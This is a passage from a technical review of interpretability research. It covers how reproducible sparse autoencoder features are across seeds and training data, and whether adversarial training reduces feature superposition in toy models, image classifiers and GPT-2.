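The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained on those models' own features. On GPT-2, it ranked 77% of pairs correctly after Lim and colleagues rescaled the six properties to that model, but only 41% without rescaling. All the seeds used the same data order, which probably makes their features easier to match. The method identifies latents that are likely to reappear, but it does not make a dictionary more stable.

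### Does more data help?

Longer training generally makes dictionaries agree more. In Lim and colleagues' main setting, 15% of the features that were clearly stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens, and 76% were after 1 billion. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared feature. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that sets the number of active latents for each batch of tokens instead of for each token.

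| Training tokens | BatchTopK, features shared with the reference | ReLU, features shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 25 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction was already close to the reference, but the SAE shared only a sixth of its features. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features.

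These percentages probably overstate seed stability, because the runs seem to have shared a starting point. In two of the three examples of matched features that Ghosh and colleagues give, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a smaller random sample eventually gives the same features as the full one under two conditions. As the total amount of data grows, training must come close to the lowest possible loss, and all dictionaries with that loss must contain the same features. More data makes the estimate of the loss more accurate, but it cannot help if several different dictionaries are equally good. The second condition would fail if many sets of directions worked about equally well within a low-dimensional subspace, which may be why some features stay unstable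 even after 10 billion tokens.

### The parallel with robust attribution training

Robust Attribution Regularization penalizes changes in an explanation between nearby inputs. The closest counterpart for dictionaries is a 2024 method by Marks and colleagues that trains two SAEs together and penalizes differences between their features, which takes twice the compute. Archetypal SAEs and aligned training restrict the weights instead, much as low-curvature networks restrict their layers. Robust attribution training also has an attack stage that searches for the worst case, which none of these dictionary methods has.

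A saliency map may be right to change when the input does, but a difference between dictionaries trained with different seeds never reflects a change in the language model, because the model is the same in every run. Agreement between runs does not prove that a dictionary is right, however. If several dictionaries describe the activations equally well, a method that always returns the same one has only chosen consistently among them.

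Both kinds of objective can reward a poor explanation. A dictionary frozen at a shared random start would be identical in every run, like the constant saliency map. Explained variance would reveal this extreme case but could miss a milder one. Unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction, so an SAE could drop many of them and lose almost no explained variance. Some rare features, such as the one for country names in Supreme Court citations, might disappear with them.

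## Does adversarially training the underlying model make its dictionary features cleaner?

Archetypal SAEs and aligned training change only the dictionary, but it is also possible to change the language model. SAEs are used because models store features in superposition, meaning that the features overlap, so a model with fewer overlapping features should be easier to describe. Several researchers suspect that adversarial training, which already gives image classifiers readable gradients, produces such models.

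### How interference helps an attacker

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores five features. Their directions v₁ to v₅ have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If the features have strengths a₁ to a₅, the layer's activation is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The next layer can read the strength of feature j by taking the inner product of h with that feature's direction:

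vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The sum on the right is the interference. The two nearest directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.31 with vⱼ, and the other two have −0.81.

Now let an attacker change the five strengths by a vector of length e. The readout moves furthest when each strength changes in proportion to its cosine similarity with feature j. Before any threshold, the readout then changes by

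e · √(1 + 2 · 0.31² + 2 · 0.81²) = e · √(5/2) ≈ 1.58e

In a layer with five dimensions, the directions could be perpendicular, and then the readout could change by at most e. In the plane, an attacker can move feature j's readout by 1.22e without changing feature j, which would be impossible if the directions didn't overlap. In general, when N directions of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible over n dimensions, the largest change in a readout is e·√(N/n). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, it is 2.24e.

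Networks suppress some of this interference with a negative bias followed by a ReLU. In the pentagon, a bias of −0.31 cancels the false readout from one neighboring feature of strength 1. If both neighbors are active, the false readout is 0.62, and half of it gets through. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, both neighbors are active on only 0.25%. This error therefore adds little to the training loss, but an attacker can cause it deliberately.

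### Taking the overlap away

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism on a task where they could compute the right answer after any change to the input. Each class has its own set of inputs, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the highest total. A linear network compresses all the inputs into a few dimensions and then reads out a score for each class. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

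With fewer dimensions than classes, the class directions have to overlap. To push the network from class j toward class k, the best perturbation of a given length changes each input in proportion to

vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which it reads the two classes. The attack therefore changes inputs that have nothing to do with either class, which may be why adversarial perturbations look like noise. Projected gradient descent, which doesn't use this formula, found nearly the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity with the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

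Stevinson and colleagues then reduced the overlap in three ways.

- They gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength tested.
- They fixed the number of dimensions and varied the number of classes. Accuracy under attack was higher with fewer classes.
- They forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

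The second test also changes how hard the task is, but together the three tests are good evidence that overlap alone can make a network vulnerable. They don't show that all vulnerability comes from overlap, and Stevinson and colleagues don't claim this. For example, the linear classifier described by Tsipras and colleagues, which averages 10,000 weak features, fails under attack even though it reads every feature separately.

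Overlap also explains less in networks with more dimensions. In vision transformers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions predicted the pattern of an attack well when the last hidden layer had two dimensions (correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16).

### Adversarial training in toy models

The idea that superposition causes vulnerability goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Its toy model is trained to compress a list of feature strengths into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct the list. When features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero, overlapping features are rarely active at the same time, so the network stores more of them. As sparsity rose, the network became easier to attack, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. More training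 data may not help, because storing features in superposition remains the best strategy even with unlimited sparse data.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that robust models would store fewer features and perform worse, but might be easier to interpret. They briefly tried adversarial training as a way to reduce superposition, but prioritized other approaches because of its cost and complexity.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, carried out that experiment in full. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions and reconstructs them:

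h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Its length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared entries of W roughly counts the stored features. Dividing by the number of hidden dimensions gives

features per dimension = ‖W‖_F² / 20

A value above 1 means that the network uses superposition. (The printed formula divides by n, a letter that the paper uses for both the number of features and the number of dimensions. Only the second gives features per dimension.)

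The attack adds a little random noise and then takes one gradient step that is 10% as long as the average input. Adversarial training weighted the loss on clean and attacked inputs equally. At a given level of sparsity, the adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis compared directly, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard network.

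Vulnerability depends on more than the number of features per dimension. The robust networks often withstood attacks better than expected from their number of features. Vulnerability also dropped when networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy model to find which features adversarial training removes. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features were strong, with values multiplied by 6, and the other 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while the standard network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards the features that an attack can easily disrupt,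 so fewer features share the space.

The setup nearly guarantees this outcome. The attack's length is a tenth of the average input's, or about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker can therefore overwrite any weak feature, and the network loses little by ignoring it. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently removed more features than standard training. The experiment shows what can happen when a model's fragile features are also its weakest, but real models may have fragile features that matter more.

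### Sparse autoencoders on robust image classifiers

The toy model's count can't be computed for a real network, because nobody knows the network's true features, so Gorton and Lewis used an SAE's reconstruction error instead. They took four published ResNet18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, one with standard training and three with adversarial training against L2 perturbations of length 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the output of each of the network's four stages, after standardizing each network's activations so that differences in scale wouldn't affect the comparison. With 8, 16 or 32 active latents, the SAEs had lower errors on the more robust networks.

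They also counted how many latents were active on clean and attacked images, averaging over 100,000 images of each kind.

| Part of the network | Clean images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, the multi-step attack increased the number of active latents from 126 to 351. The interference account predicts this increase, because an attacker who exploits interference has to activate many unrelated features slightly.

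But an SAE may also activate extra latents whenever an activation differs from those in its training data. Random noise can switch on hundreds of latents in a large dictionary, so a random change of the same length would be a useful control. Gorton and Lewis don't state which of the four networks these counts come from, so the table can't show whether adversarial training keeps the set of active latents steadier under attack.

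### Does a lower error mean less superposition?

Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition should raise an SAE's error because the SAE has more features to learn, more of them are active at once, and it confuses features whose directions overlap. They write that they have no hypothesis for how a change in the network could lower the error without reducing superposition.

Adversarial training would lower SAE error, even if the overlap between features stayed the same, if it made the classifier respond to fewer things in each image. For example, two networks could each store four features along four perpendicular directions, so that neither has any superposition. Each image activates one feature in the first network and two in the second, with strengths that vary independently. An SAE limited to one active latent can reconstruct the first network's activations perfectly but not the second's,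 because one number cannot describe two independent strengths.

The error can also fall if most of the variation in the activations is along a few directions, because a few latents can then capture most of it. Squeezing the same features into fewer directions would increase their overlap, so the error could fall while interference rises. Stevinson and colleagues saw signs of this in vision transformers on CIFAR-10. As stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that explained 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, the correlation between the pattern of an attack and the overlaps between classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

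A lower error at equal sparsity shows that a few dictionary directions describe the robust network better. Less superposition is a plausible reason, and the toy models support it, but the lower error alone does not rule out other reasons. Training SAEs on the toy models, where the number of stored features is known, would show how closely error and superposition are related.

### When robust training adds features

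Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. Their measure starts from the share of an SAE's total activation that goes to each latent. If zᵢₛ is the strength of latent i on sample s, the share is

pᵢ = Σₛ zᵢₛ / Σⱼ Σₛ zⱼₛ

The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

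F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four latents have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons in the layer and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition.

They validated the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. Values computed from SAE codes correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the toy models' own weights. In another test, F leveled off as the dictionary grew, but only if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the SAE split single features into several latents. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same SAE settings.

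For the main experiment, they trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18s on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes, network width and the strength of the training attack. For each setting, they fitted a line to F against attack strength and divided its slope by F under standard training. A positive slope means that adversarial training adds features.

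The direction depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network:

- With two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Each step up the scale from 2 to 3, 5 and 10 classes lowered the slope by 0.745, with a standard error of 0.122.
- Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. The slope rose by 0.220 for each unit of log width, with a standard error of 0.037.
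- In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, but the last two stages gained up to four times as many. In a network a quarter as wide, the gains in the late layers vanished.

According to Bereska and colleagues, a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one with scarce capacity drops features. Elhage and colleagues had predicted that all networks would drop features.

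Two choices in the analysis could affect the slopes. First, the regressions combine measurements on clean and attacked images, and the attacks get stronger as the adversarial training does. If attacks activate extra latents, as they did in ResNet18, part of a positive slope may come from the test images rather than from a change in the network. Second, every SAE had the same sparsity penalty. If adversarial training halves a layer's activations, the squared error falls to a quarter but the penalty only to a half, so the penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the error and can suppress latents. Gorton and Lewis standardized their activations to avoid such effects, but Bereska and colleagues describe no such step.

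The fitted line also describes some tasks poorly. With three classes, moderate adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. One reported statistic is also inconsistent. The slopes were 1.467 lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, with a reported error of 0.156. If that is a standard error, the t-statistic would be −9.4, not the published −2.4. These problems would not easily produce opposite effects in narrow and wide networks, so the conclusion that the direction varies is more secure than the size of any one slope.

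### Do the two studies measure the same thing?

Gorton and Lewis measure how well a fixed number of latents reconstructs each activation, while Bereska and colleagues measure how evenly a network uses its latents across many inputs. Either measure can rise while the other falls.

Suppose each image activates the same 10 features, with strengths that vary independently. F is then 10, and an SAE limited to one active latent has a large error. Now suppose adversarial training changes the network so that each image activates only one of 100 equally common features. F rises to 100, and the error falls to zero. Superposition has decreased as measured by the error but increased as measured by F. Yet if the layer has 100 dimensions, all the feature directions can be perpendicular in both cases, so there need not be any interference in either.

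The results may therefore not conflict. They also come from different tasks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which ResNet-18 separates using a 512-dimensional layer, so capacity is scarce and both studies' accounts imply that adversarial training should remove features. The late layers that gained features were in ResNet-18s with only ten classes to separate. Applying both measures to the same networks, with clean images and standardized activations, would show how much of the disagreement is real. A direct comparison of interference would also need the angles between features that are active together, which neither measure uses.

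### A test on a language model

In a second paper, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) compared SAEs on standard and adversarially trained versions of GPT-2 Small. Elimadi trained both versions from the published model on the same additional billion tokens, in the same order. For the robust version, a ten-step attack shifted each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model) by up to 10% of the average embedding length. These attacked inputs received half the weight in the training loss. After training, the attack raised the standard model's average loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

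The number of attack steps matters. Elimadi first trained a model from scratch against a one-step attack. The model's loss was 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under the ten-step attack, so it had learned to resist only the weaker one. The toy-model studies also trained and tested with one-step attacks, although a network with a single hidden layer is less prone to this failure.

Elimadi trained three SAEs on each model, all with 12,288 latents and an average of 32 active per token. The squared reconstruction error averaged 1.129 for the robust model, 2.7% lower than the standard model's 1.160. The difference is small but much larger than the variation between seeds. In one pair of SAEs, the loss was 12% lower for the robust model when every activation was rescaled to the same length.

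The models then completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Both predicted the recipient's name correctly more than 99% of the time. Across 1,000 prompts, 1,612 latents were active at the relevant words in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one, a 26% reduction. Elimadi also scored each latent by its effect on the answer. In the standard model, 343 latents accounted for 90% of the total effect, compared with 276 in the robust model. These are 21% and 23% of the active latents, so the robust model used fewer latents but did not concentrate the task on a smaller fraction of them.

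A separate measurement that needs no SAE showed that activation variance was concentrated in fewer directions in the more robust models. Elimadi takes this to confirm that their representations are simpler. The result also supports the alternative explanation for the lower SAE errors, because concentrated variance makes activations easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap less.

If the robust model's features are simpler, the mechanism behind a behavior might be simpler too. To test this, Elimadi looked for small circuits, sets of connections between a model's components that reproduce a behavior on their own. Elimadi kept the highest-scoring connections and replaced the signals on all the others with those from a prompt with the names swapped. The table gives the share of the original performance that remained. The complete model has 32,491 connections.

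| Connections kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Elimadi emphasizes the first size at which each circuit reaches a target. The robust model needed 2,000 connections to recover 95% of the performance, while the standard model needed 16,000. The other robust models that passed the checks showed the same pattern, as did a pair trained on different text. But this measure exaggerates the difference, because the robust circuit drops back to 0.92 at 4,000 connections, where the standard one has 0.90. At 512 connections, the standard circuit performs better. So although the robust model had fewer active latents, its circuit was not smaller at every level of accuracy.

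### Are the features easier to understand?

Lower error and fewer active latents don't show that a person can understand the latents. If a model stops distinguishing lawyers from judges, for example, one latent can replace two. The dictionary then has fewer features, but the new feature is no clearer than the two it replaced.

Elimadi lists as an open question whether less superposition makes real robust models more interpretable. Bereska and colleagues say that answering it requires measures of interpretability beyond their own. They point out that if features became readable only because there were fewer of them, adversarial training would always have reduced their number, but some networks gained features. Those networks may have replaced shortcuts with features closer to those people use, or adversarial training may make models more interpretable only where capacity is scarce.

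A natural next test would be to score automatic descriptions of the latents for the two GPT-2 models. These scores would need to be checked against seed stability, because SAEs trained on a model with random weights can also get high description scores. Elimadi's experiment already has three SAEs per model, which is enough for this check.

Activation stability also needs its own test. Elimadi's training attack moved each embedding by at most a tenth of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length are that close only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995, which is rare for different words. Replacing a word with a synonym is therefore a much larger change than those the robust model was trained to resist. Repeating Li and colleagues' synonym test on both models would show whether the robust model's latents stay active more reliably anyway.

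### The dictionary of a different model

Adversarial training produces a new model, so a dictionary trained on it, like a saliency map from a retrained classifier, may not describe the original. The toy experiments suggest that if robust training removes fragile features, an SAE trained on the robust model cannot find them, even though the original model still uses them. An auditor looking for an unreliable cue behind the original model's decisions might therefore not find it in the cleaner dictionary.

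The adversarially trained model may also be worse at some tasks. Elimadi had models complete sentences such as one that gives the year a war began and leaves out the year it ended. The score is the probability the model assigns to later years minus the probability it assigns to the rest. It was 0.71 for the original GPT-2, 0.67 after standard further training, and 0.44 for the robust model. Across the six adversarially trained versions, the score fell as robustness rose, but accuracy on the names task stayed above 99%.

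Adversarial training also takes more compute. With a ten-step attack and a loss on both clean and attacked text, each update takes about twelve passes through the model instead of one. Elimadi limited the extra compute by starting from a finished model. Training from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens had not worked, because even the standard model chose the right name only 55% of the time.
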